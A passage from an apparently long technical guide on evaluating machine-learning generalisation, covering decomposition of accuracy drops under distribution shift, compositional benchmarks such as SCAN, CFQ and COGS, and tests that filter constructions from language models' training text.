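- *Unfamiliar inputs* account for the last 3 points. The model never trained on delivery emails and makes more mistakes on them than on billing emails.

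Each part suggests a different remedy. If shared inputs are harder, retraining on the old data with more weight on examples like the new ones may be enough. If the answers have changed, the company needs new labels or an extra input that explains the change. If the inputs are unfamiliar, it needs labelled examples of the new kind.

The decomposition also checks the test itself. In a covariate-shift test, the part of the drop attributed to changed answers should be close to zero. Here it is more than half, so it would be wrong to present all 13 points as a failure to handle new kinds of email.

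### Estimating the parts from data

Real inputs rarely fall into three neat groups, and nobody knows p(x) and q(x). Cai and colleagues therefore train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones. Let π(x) be its estimate of the probability that x is new. If there are equally many old and new examples, the evaluator gives each old example the weight π(x) and each new example the weight 1 − π(x). A further formula corrects for unequal numbers. An old example that looks typical of the old data gets almost no weight, while one that could have come from either dataset gets a weight of about a half. The weighted average loss on the old examples estimates E_S[r_old], and that on the new examples estimates E_S[r_new]. The evaluator should use examples that the original model did not train on, or overfitting will look like an effect of the shift.

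Cai and colleagues tried the method on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They built the shifts themselves, so they knew which part should be large. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with standard errors between about 0.3 and 1.3 points.

| Old data → new data | Harder shared inputs | Changed answers | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
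| Only people up to 25 → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25 → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. If the model's inputs leave out education, people with the same inputs have different chances of having a job in the two states, so p(y|x) changes. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. As with the product reviews, whether there is a concept shift depends on what the input includes.

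The two experiments on age show that the estimates give only rough guidance on remedies. When the training data contained nobody over 25, the estimates pointed to collecting data on older people, and doing so raised accuracy on all ages from 66% to 73%. When young people were only over-represented, unfamiliar inputs still made up the largest part of the drop, yet reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two input-related parts of the drop can be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest thinking of them as similar in practice.

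### When the inputs barely overlap

If no input occurs in both distributions, S does not exist and the decomposition is invalid. This happens with the earlier split at 100 words, because no email is both short and long. The evaluator must then rely on how the test was built to show that the answers have not changed, and on a matched test to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity.

A small overlap is more treacherous because the program still returns three numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 old examples and as many new ones. The domain classifier gives 9,900 of the old examples a probability of 0.001 of being new, and the other 100 a probability of 0.5. A standard formula for the effective sample size of a weighted average is

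(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is about 143, so the estimate is roughly as uncertain as one from 143 equally weighted examples. Even an exact estimate would describe only the unusual inputs that both sides share, so the answers to all other inputs might have changed without affecting it.

Overlap tends to shrink as inputs become more detailed. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) explains this for medical and social studies that compare treated and untreated people. The more investigators record about each person, the more closely the records predict who received the treatment, at least in some subgroups. Images and texts are very detailed, and Fomin's classifier easily told datasets apart, which suggests that the prompt datasets overlap little.

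Replacing x with a less detailed description, such as a few of the variables or the features that a neural network computes from an image, can increase the overlap, but it changes what the parts of the drop mean. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use in satellite images, with older images for training and newer ones for the test. One had ordinary training, and the other used DANN, a method that trains a network to compute features that look alike for old and new images. The total drops were similar, at 7.4 points with ordinary training and 7.0 with DANN. With ordinary training, nearly all of the drop fell under inputs, whereas with DANN, 5.3 points fell under changed answers. The images and their correct labels were the same for both networks. DANN had made the features of old and new images harder to tell apart, but the same features now went with different answers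 in the two sets.

The method is also limited to comparing two distributions at a time, and the performance measure must be an average over individual examples. Accuracy meets this requirement, but the error rate of the worst-off group and AUC do not. AUC compares pairs of examples, so the method can't directly decompose its fall from 0.997 to 0.912. Evaluators can apply the method with WhyShift, an open-source package used in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), a study of a model for tabular data.

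### Finer decompositions

A small average drop can hide a large one for some people. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. Their method first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost more accuracy than a preset limit, with separate tests for changed inputs and changed answers. If one has, the method looks for a few variables that could explain the loss. These variables are candidates for an expert to examine, because the method keeps every explanation the data don't rule out.

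In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) estimate how much each variable contributes to a drop in performance. In their example, a model that predicts hospital readmission does worse on heart-failure patients than on patients in general, mainly because some diagnoses occur at different rates. Retraining may help if the patients really have different illnesses, but if doctors merely record the illnesses differently, changing how they keep records may be better.

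*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) also requires a causal graph showing which variables influence which. In the earlier influenza example, an epidemic changes only how many patients are infected, but this alters both p(x) and p(y|x), so the three-part decomposition could divide the effect of one cause among several parts. Given a graph in which influenza causes fever, Zhang and colleagues can attribute the whole drop to the change in infection rate. Somebody has to supply the graph, because data alone generally can't establish it.

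### Is one shifted test enough?

Even a well-built test with a fully explained drop covers only one shift. The study by Boglioni and colleagues, which supplied the earlier evaluation card, shows how much results can depend on the choice of shift. Besides the five inference datasets already described, it used RTE, WNLI and ANLI. The researchers fine-tuned OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and OLMo2 models with 7 to 32 billion, training each model three times on 32, 64 or 128 examples. Excluding the neutral pairs left two possible answers, so chance accuracy was 50%.

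The table gives the average accuracy of the largest models after training on 128 SNLI examples.

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion | OLMo2, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

An evaluator who tested OPT only on MNLI would report 86.0% and conclude that it generalises well, but on PAWS alone the model would appear to perform at chance. Which model looks better also depends on the test, since OPT is 16 points ahead of OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points behind it on PAWS.

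During fine-tuning, scores on two shifted tests both tend to rise as the model gets better at the task, much as they do in accuracy on the line, so a plain correlation between them would not be very informative. Boglioni and colleagues therefore correlated only the remainders described earlier, a method called partial correlation.

The two correlations can differ greatly. Suppose a model scores 70%, 80% and 90% in distribution at three points in training. It scores 60%, 72% and 80% on one shifted test, and 60%, 68% and 80% on another. The plain correlation between the shifted tests is 0.97. After subtracting each test's straight-line fit against the in-distribution score, the correlation is −1, because one test is above its line whenever the other is below by the same amount.

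The partial correlations showed no consistent pattern across models. They were not stronger in larger models and did not clearly depend on whether the model was trained on SNLI or MNLI. Fitting straight lines instead of flexible curves made little difference. Every model did poorly on at least one test set, although each test set had at least one model that did well on it.

Part of this irregularity may be noise. After training on SNLI, all four OPT models stayed within about three points of chance on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. When a model is guessing, the difference between its score and chance is mostly luck, so it can't be expected to correlate with anything. Three runs are also few for results this unstable. The largest OLMo2 model averaged 81.8% on SNLI after training on MNLI, but with a spread of 24.8 points either way. The absence of a pattern is therefore weaker evidence than the differences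 in the table, several of which are much larger than the variation between runs.

Boglioni and colleagues also note that they could not afford to test larger models, and that they studied only inference because other tasks lack enough dedicated shifted tests. Their models are far behind the best ones of late 2026. Newer models might give more consistent results, but an evaluator would have to show this.

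Running several tests that each shift a different property, and reporting each score separately, is safer than relying on one test or an average. These tests can still miss the effect of shifts that occur together. In the satellite images of *WILDS*, accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the test images also came from later years than the training images. Testing region and year separately would have missed that difference, so if users will meet two shifts at once, one test should combine them.

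## Testing compositional generalisation

In a compositional test, such as the earlier one with the red bowl, the shifted property is the way familiar elements combine. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the requirements as three conditions. Let P be the set of elements, R the set of rules for combining them, and C the set of combinations, each of which applies a rule to certain elements. Then

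P_test ⊆ P_train

R_test ⊆ R_train

C_test ∩ C_train = ∅

In a compositional test, every element and rule also occurs in the training data, but none of the tested combinations do. If an element is missing from training, the model may fail only because it doesn't know a word. An evaluator can guarantee these conditions by using a program to generate the data from a grammar, so many compositional tests use small artificial languages.

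### Splitting SCAN's commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, which pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. Its grammar has 13 words and six actions and generates 20,910 commands.

| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |
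| jump around right | RTURN JUMP, four times over |

Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, five times each. They split the commands in several ways. The table gives the average accuracy of the best configuration on each split, so it slightly overstates the networks' accuracy.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Accuracy |
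|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 80% | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | those needing up to 22 actions | those needing 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "turn left" alone, and everything without it | "turn left" in longer commands | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | "jump" alone, and everything without it | "jump" in longer commands | 1.2% |

The random test set consists of new commands made from parts that occurred in training. Even when Lake and Baroni cut the training set to 2% of all commands, it still contained every test command without "and" or "after", and both halves of every longer one. The network mostly had to join two halves that it had already been trained on.

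The two new-verb splits gave opposite results, although they look alike. In the "turn left" split, the training data includes "turn left" only as a complete command, but the action LTURN still appears in many other answers, such as the one for "walk left". In the "jump" split, JUMP appears only in the answer to the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni concede that this may leave a network without evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training data and tested the network on the rest. Accuracy was 38.3% with 8 such commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

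Familiarity is therefore a matter of degree, and a report on a compositional test should state how many training contexts each element appeared in. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested networks on new combinations of words that had appeared in other combinations during training, and found considerable generalisation.

In the length split, part of the trouble was knowing when to stop. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. (Deeper and new sentence structures pose further problems, which the next section covers.)

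### Measuring how new the combinations are

Holding out one verb tests one kind of novelty, and the choice of verb is arbitrary. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure novelty across a whole dataset. They call the elements atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. Suppose the training set consists of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set consists of "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The names, verbs and question patterns occur equally often in both sets, but each verb has moved to the other pattern.

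In the Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) dataset, the atoms are the rules that a program used to generate a question. The program records these rules and the dependencies between them as a diagram of nodes and arrows. A compound is any connected part of that diagram.

To compare training and test data, they use the Chernoff coefficient. If p_k is the relative frequency of item k in training and q_k its frequency in the test, the coefficient and the divergence are

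C_α = Σ p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

D = 1 − C_α

A divergence of 0 means that the frequencies are identical, and 1 means that the two sets have nothing in common. For example, suppose three compounds have frequencies (0.5, 0.5, 0) in training and (0, 0.5, 0.5) in the test. The first and third contribute nothing because each is missing from one set. The second contributes 0.5^α × 0.5^(1−α) = 0.5 for any α, so the divergence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

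The value of α matters when an item is common on one side and rare on the other. Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms, whose frequencies should match closely, and α = 0.1 for compounds, where it matters more whether a compound occurs in training at all. If two items have frequencies (0.9, 0.1) in training and (0.1, 0.9) in the test, their divergence is 0.40 as atoms but only 0.15 as compounds, because both occur in training. If the second item is missing from training, making the training frequencies (1, 0), the compound divergence rises to 0.87.

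Compounds overlap, so simple counting would count the same novelty several times. If "directed" nearly always occurs inside "who directed", a test set without the larger compound will usually lack the smaller one too. Each compound G therefore gets a weight in every example that contains it:

w(G) = 1 − P(G′ | G)

Of the larger compounds that surround G in this example, G′ is the one that surrounds it most often in the whole dataset. P(G′ | G) is the share of G's occurrences in the dataset that lie inside G′. If that share is 60%, the weight is 0.4, and if G never occurs outside G′, the weight is zero. When G occurs several times in one example, its weight is the highest of those values.

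A program then builds the split by adding examples one at a time to the training or test set, choosing each to keep the two divergences close to their targets. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the program can reach while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. For CFQ, this was about 0.7, so some test compounds still occur in training, and an MCD split meets the third of Fu and Liu's conditions only approximately.

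Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network to translate questions into database queries, using about 96,000 CFQ questions. Accuracy was 97% to 99% on random splits and 15% to 19% on MCD splits. On intermediate splits, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while the difference in length between training and test examples explained only 11% to 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the same relation holds for networks designed for compositional generalisation.

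Keysers and colleagues recommend choosing settings such as the learning rate on a random split. Tuning on examples from the MCD test distribution would reveal what kind of novelty the test contains.

The method has two drawbacks. First, it needs a record of how each example was put together, and text written by people doesn't come with one. Second, as Kim and Linzen (2020) argue in *COGS*, the resulting split may not correspond to any identifiable linguistic distinction. A low score then shows that a model has trouble with new combinations in general, but not which ones.

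### Five tests on one language

"Compositional" also covers several abilities, and a model may have some without others. In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues separated five of these abilities and tested each on an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. In this language, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C, and "echo A B C" doubles the last letter to give A B C C. Instructions can be nested.

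*Systematicity* is the ability to recombine known parts. The researchers tested it by removing four pairs of adjacent instructions, such as "swap repeat", from the training data and then giving the models inputs that contained them.

*Productivity* is the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. The models were trained on inputs with up to eight instructions and tested on inputs with at least nine.

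*Substitutivity* means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers gave four instructions a second name. In one version of the test, the two names were equally common, while in the other, the new name appeared only in very short training inputs.

*Localism* means working out the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its immediate parts. For "echo append C, prepend B, A", the researchers had a model compute the innermost part ("prepend B, A", which gives A B), replaced that part with the model's answer, and repeated this until nothing was left to compute. They then checked whether the final answer matched the one the model gave when it received the whole input in one go.

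*Overgeneralisation* is applying a rule where the data contain an exception, as children do when they say "goed" instead of "went". The researchers gave a few instruction pairs an irregular meaning and measured how often a model gave the regular answer instead. They recorded the highest rate reached during training.

| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out accuracy | 79% | 85% | 92% |
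| Systematicity | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | 30% | 31% | 50% |
| Substitutivity, names equally common | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| Substitutivity, new name only in short inputs | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| Localism | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The convolutional network combines neighbouring symbols layer by layer, while the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, can relate any two symbols directly. The tests have no pass mark, but the Transformer clearly does well on synonyms and badly on localism and productivity. It leads on every test except localism, where the convolutional network leads.

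The scores also measure different things. The substitutivity and localism scores count how often two answers agree, even if both are wrong. A model can therefore score well on synonyms by getting both versions right. In the harder synonym test, the Transformer's answers agreed only 34% of the time among pairs with at least one wrong answer, which is weak evidence that it treated the words as equivalent. A high overgeneralisation score shows that a model has picked up the rule, but a good learner should eventually learn the exceptions too.

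The localism failures occurred because no instruction in training had applied directly to a string of more than five letters. A model could often handle "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", although the answer is the same. The models seem to have learned what "reverse" does to strings of familiar lengths rather than a general operation. Hupkes and colleagues warn against using the table to judge the three designs, since they did not tune the settings and ran each model only three times.

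### COGS

COGS brings the same kind of test closer to English. The model translates a sentence into a logical form, a formula that records who did what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula is

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers are the positions of the words, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks "the". So x₂ is an eating event, the hedgehog is its agent and the cake is what gets eaten.

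Kim and Linzen generated 24,155 training examples with deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training, but the test includes sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. The test covers 21 such cases, with 1,000 sentences each. In 18 of them, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure in which it did not occur during training. The other three involve new sentence structures.

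Recurrent networks and Transformers, trained from scratch, scored 96% to 99% on ordinary held-out sentences but averaged 16% to 35% on the generalisation set. Generalisation scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across runs that differed only in the random seed.

Later models scored much higher, but their averages can hide failures on the structural cases. A model that solved all 18 word-level cases and none of the three structural ones would score 18/21, or 86%. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) list similar results for the pretrained model T5, which scored 83% overall, with 97% on the word-level cases and 0%, 0% and 9% on the structural ones. Reports on COGS should therefore give separate scores for the two groups. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the word-level cases as learning to fill fixed templates, so even 97% on them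 is a modest achievement.

Low scores can also mislead. COGS counts an answer as correct only if every symbol matches, and it writes each variable as three symbols (an x, an underscore and a number). Wu and colleagues deleted the x and the underscore, which leaves the meaning unchanged. A Transformer's accuracy then rose from 62% to 81% on one type of test case, where the model has to use a name as an object after seeing it only in isolation. Wu and colleagues also report that other researchers raised a Transformer's overall score from 35% to 81% by changing how it encoded word positions and how long it trained. Much of the original gap came from the notation and the training settings, though the structural cases stayed hard.

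Simplifying the notation can remove part of a sentence's meaning. One popular version of COGS drops the variables and writes "A zebra needs to walk" in a form that means "a zebra needs a zebra to walk". Models score higher on this version partly because its formulas no longer specify which zebra walks.

### Pretrained models and reinforcement learning

Fu and Liu tested two pretrained language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). They fine-tuned each on the training part of a benchmark, using either supervised learning alone or supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning. In the version of reinforcement learning shown here, the model produces eight complete answers to each question and receives a reward for every entirely correct one. GeoQuery contains human-written questions about US geography.

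| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, three MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 28.2% | 32.1% |

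Accuracy on CFQ has risen a lot, from under 20% in 2019 to about 80%. Accuracy on SCAN's length split has hardly changed, and on "turn left" both models score below the 90.3% that Lake and Baroni's best small network reached. The COGS averages are just under the 86% that a model could reach without solving any structural case, though an average alone can't show where the errors are. All these figures come from small, two-year-old models, so they are poor evidence about the best models of late 2026.

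Reinforcement learning helped in every row, usually by one to four points. To see what had changed, Fu and Liu sampled ten answers per question from the Llama models on SCAN's length split. At least one of the ten was correct for 23.8% of questions after either kind of training. A single sampled answer was correct 11.0% of the time after supervised training and 18.6% after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Wrong answers from the supervised models also contained more of the three-symbol sequences common in the training data, which suggests that these models were reusing familiar fragments.

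### Degrees of novelty, in language and in pictures

These benchmarks differ in how much of the test material is new to the model. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by a scale that the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley proposed in 1994.

| Level | What the model has to handle | Benchmarks at this level |
|---|---|---|
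| Weak | new combinations, with each word in a position it also had in training | SCAN's random split; the systematicity test of *Compositionality decomposed* |
| Quasi | the same, also inside embedded clauses | SCAN's length split, at least |
| Strong | words in positions they never had in training | SCAN's new-verb splits, without embedding; COGS |

Some of these placements are inferred from how the data were generated. The top level is easier to reach than it sounds if a model can get there by filling templates, as in the word-level cases of COGS. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation either.

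Most tests with pictures are at the weak level. Keysers and colleagues describe two datasets for visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question about it. CLEVR has a split that changes which colours go with which objects. With SQOOP, the model is trained on some pairs of objects and tested on all pairs. In a more recent type of test, the model has to copy a picture with one change, such as swapping the colours of two objects. Vegner and colleagues class such tests as weak because a colour always plays the same part in a picture, filling a shape and never, for example, forming only the outline.

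Puzzles such as those in ARC, where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid, may be harder in this sense. But there is no systematic description of how they were made, so nobody can say exactly which combinations are new. Vision also has no agreed equivalent of grammar, so it is less clear what a "new position" would be.

Learning speed is another kind of evidence. If a learner recombines concepts, the data it needs should grow roughly in proportion to the number of concepts, not the number of combinations. Vegner and colleagues cite a study of image generators in which the number of training steps needed grew exponentially with the number of attributes separating a new combination from familiar ones.

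### Does correct behaviour show compositional representations?

Hadley was responding to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and thought it required mental representations built from reusable parts. Vegner and colleagues therefore distinguish behavioural systematicity, which is giving correct outputs for new combinations, from representational systematicity, which is having internal states made of parts that the system recombines. Every benchmark described so far measures behaviour rather than internal representations.

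One of Lake and Baroni's networks shows how a model may score well without learning the underlying rule. In a typical run on the "turn left" split, it reached about 90% accuracy and made only 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong. A person who understood the words would hardly make that mistake, so the network had probably not learned the rule.

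Failing a test also doesn't show that a network lacks suitable representations. A later stage of processing might not use them, much as a distracted child may fail a task it understands. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment in which a Transformer had to recombine hidden variables. The researchers could read the variables from its internal states, but the model did not use them for new combinations and failed.

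Researchers who study the internals of models have found evidence on both sides. Some have extracted "function vectors", internal patterns that represent an operation and have a predictable effect when inserted into another context. Others have found patterns by which large language models link an object to its properties. In contrast, a Transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan predicted the next turn very well, but its implied street map contained impossible roads, and many of its routes became invalid when it was forced to take detours. Reading a concept from a model's internal states also does not prove that the model uses it.

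Vegner and colleagues conclude that representations, not task performance, drive generalisation, and that claims to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn need evidence about those representations. Many practical claims don't need such evidence. If a company wants to know whether a model handles new combinations of products and complaints, a well-built behavioural test on a sample of those combinations is enough. Evidence about representations becomes valuable when the claim extends to combinations unlike any in the test, because the behavioural score doesn't guarantee performance on them.

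### From artificial to natural data

The company's question also depends on whether results from artificial languages carry over to ordinary text. Hupkes and colleagues used an artificial language for their five tests because success and failure on natural text are both hard to interpret. A model may fail because it could fit its training text largely without learning the rules, or succeed through memory and rough heuristics. But real language is less regular than an artificial one. An idiom's meaning does not follow from its words, so a model that always applied the rules would get it wrong.

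Lake and Baroni also ran a small test with natural language. They trained a network to translate short English sentences into French and added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with the invented translation "je suis daxiste". The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", which included "he is not daxy" and "you are very daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "tired" replaced "daxy", but it had seen "tired" in 80 different constructions during training. The failure therefore resembles the one with "jump", though a single invented adjective and eight sentences are weak evidence.

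Comparisons between models give more reason for doubt. Sun and colleagues found little agreement between model rankings on natural and synthetic splits. Fu and Liu found that, after supervised training, Qwen beats Llama by 6.5 points on SCAN's length split but trails it by 15 points on GeoQuery's. With only two models, this reversal could be an accident of these datasets, but it shows that testing on SCAN can't replace testing on GeoQuery.

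Making artificial data more realistic only partly helps. According to Kim and Linzen, the sentence types in COGS account for 70% to 80% of the sentences in several collections of English, but the sentences in COGS are about subjects such as hedgehogs and cakes. CFQ uses real films and people, but its program produces questions that people are unlikely to ask, such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" To test how a model handles customers' questions, an evaluator should withhold combinations from a sample of those questions, even if this gives less exact control over how the training and test data differ.

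### Combinations that a pretrained model has already met

Fu and Liu's three conditions compare a benchmark's test data with its training data. But a pretrained model has also been trained on a large part of the web, where "jump twice" and sentences with a hedgehog as the object are ordinary English. Unless the benchmark leaked, the model has probably not seen those phrases paired with SCAN's actions or COGS's formulas. For such a model, COGS tests whether it can express familiar English in a new notation. This ability is useful, but Kim and Linzen set out to measure a different one, in networks trained only on the benchmark's training set.

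After earlier exposure, a high score is no longer evidence that the model worked out the new combination from its parts. Wu and colleagues trained all their own models from scratch for this reason. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong behavioural systematicity may have to be limited to models whose training data the researcher controls. Earlier exposure does not guarantee a high score, however. The pretrained model BART failed almost completely on the "jump" split.

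That would exclude nearly every language model in wide use. For those models, the better option is the fine-tuning experiment with invented words and a control group, described in the section on contamination. SCAN's "jump" result suggests that each invented word should occur in several different contexts during fine-tuning, so that the model has evidence of what kind of word it is. The evaluator can then vary the number of contexts and report accuracy for each, as Lake and Baroni did with 8, 16 and 32 commands.

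## Testing structural generalisation

Structural tests, unlike compositional tests, do not assess meaning, so an evaluator can run them on a plain language model using only the probabilities it assigns to text.

Hupkes and colleagues distinguish syntactic tests, which concern sentence structure, from morphological tests, which concern the forms of words. Researchers typically test syntax by controlling which constructions occur in the training text, and they often test morphology with invented words.

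### Removing a construction from the training text

English allows "ever" after a negative or similar expression, as in "Nobody has ever left", but not in a plain positive statement such as "Somebody has ever left". Linguists call words like "ever" and "any" negative polarity items (NPIs). Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, tested whether a model could learn where these words belong without seeing them in every environment that allows them.

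The procedure starts with a filter, a program that finds a construction and deletes every sentence containing it. To test adverbs, Jumelet and colleagues deleted sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept "Mary rarely ate cookies". The training text still contained both "rarely" and "any", but never in that combination. They then trained separate models on the full text and the filtered text, using the same settings.

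Both groups of models then receive minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ only in the detail that makes one incorrect. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. If accuracy is almost as high after filtering, the model has extended the rule from other environments.

A language model calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. With invented figures, one pair might look like this:

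| Word | "Nobody has ever left" | "Somebody has ever left" |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody / Somebody | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| has | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| ever | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| left | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Whole sentence | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The incorrect sentence is more probable overall, so the model fails if the evaluator compares whole sentences. But "ever" is 12.5 times as probable after "Nobody has" as after "Somebody has". The model fails only because "somebody" is a more probable first word than "nobody", which has nothing to do with the rule. Jumelet and colleagues therefore compared only the probability of the polarity item.

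They trained recurrent networks on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text and tested them on nine environments, including adverbs, conditionals and questions. Average accuracy was 82% with the full text and 74% with the filtered text (chance is 50%). The drop ranged from 2 points for embedded questions to 15 for conditionals. The networks therefore relied partly on familiar word combinations, but could also extend the rule to an environment where they had never seen it apply. In 2021, Weber and colleagues also removed particular environments from the training text and found that models learn efficiently from related ones.

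Later researchers applied the method to many other constructions. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that filtering had little effect on models' grammaticality judgements. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found much larger effects in some cases. Their study is the largest of its kind, with up to 5.6 billion training tokens, though its largest model has only 356 million parameters. The table gives that model's accuracy.

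| Correct / incorrect example | Full text | Filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |

The filters explain much of the difference between earlier results and the apparent failures to generalise in the first two rows. Sindlinger and colleagues found that filters based on grammar missed too many sentences, so they deleted every sentence containing words such as "himself" or "anymore". A model can't be expected to use a word correctly if it has never seen it. Jumelet and colleagues removed polarity items from only one environment at a time, so their models could still learn the words from the other environments.

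The size of the drop also depends on the scoring method. In the second row, the incorrect sentence can be shorter because it lacks the negation, which tends to raise its score because fewer probabilities are multiplied. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted for length, accuracy was 99% with the full text and 91% after filtering, a drop of 8 points instead of 32.

Some of the remaining accuracy in the third row may come from examples the filter missed. In a hand-checked sample, that filter found 78% of the relevant sentences, and the filter for the fourth row found only 62%. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model only once, and in their smallest experiment filtering raised accuracy on reflexives by 3.6 points, so small differences may be noise.

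### What related constructions teach

Even a perfect filter leaves sentences that resemble the missing construction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these sentences matter. One test uses reflexives after a subject that contains a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The filter keeps "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" because it has no relative clause, but a model can still learn from it that the reflexive must agree with the subject.

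Dai and colleagues found such sentences using influence functions, which estimate how a model's preferences would change if a particular training sentence were given slightly more weight. For each of 15 constructions, they deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction, then retrained the model. As a control, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similar word frequencies.

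Accuracy fell further without the influential sentences than without the random ones for every construction and all five sets of initial parameters. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. The largest drops were generally for constructions that the models had barely learned in the first place. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand whether the filters had missed direct examples, so some of the influential sentences may have contained the construction.

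A model that scores well on a construction filtered out of its training data can do without direct examples, but it may have learned from closely related constructions. This is still generalisation, though a weaker form than "the model never saw this construction" suggests. Removing the related constructions too would make the test harder, but removing too many would leave the model nothing from which to infer the rule. A report should therefore describe the related constructions that remain.

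Models also do not always learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Oba and colleagues (2024), who inserted made-up words into training text. The models learned from direct examples of the tested pattern but failed to generalise from related sentences. Leftover word combinations may therefore have kept accuracy modestly above chance in some filtering experiments.

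The other main limit is computing power. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models with pieces of the training text removed, which took about 5,700 hours of GPU (graphics processor) time, although each model had only 67 million parameters. They would not have had the computing power to do this with larger models. Repeating it for a leading commercial model would be far more expensive, and outsiders usually don't have its training text.

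### Asking for forms of made-up words

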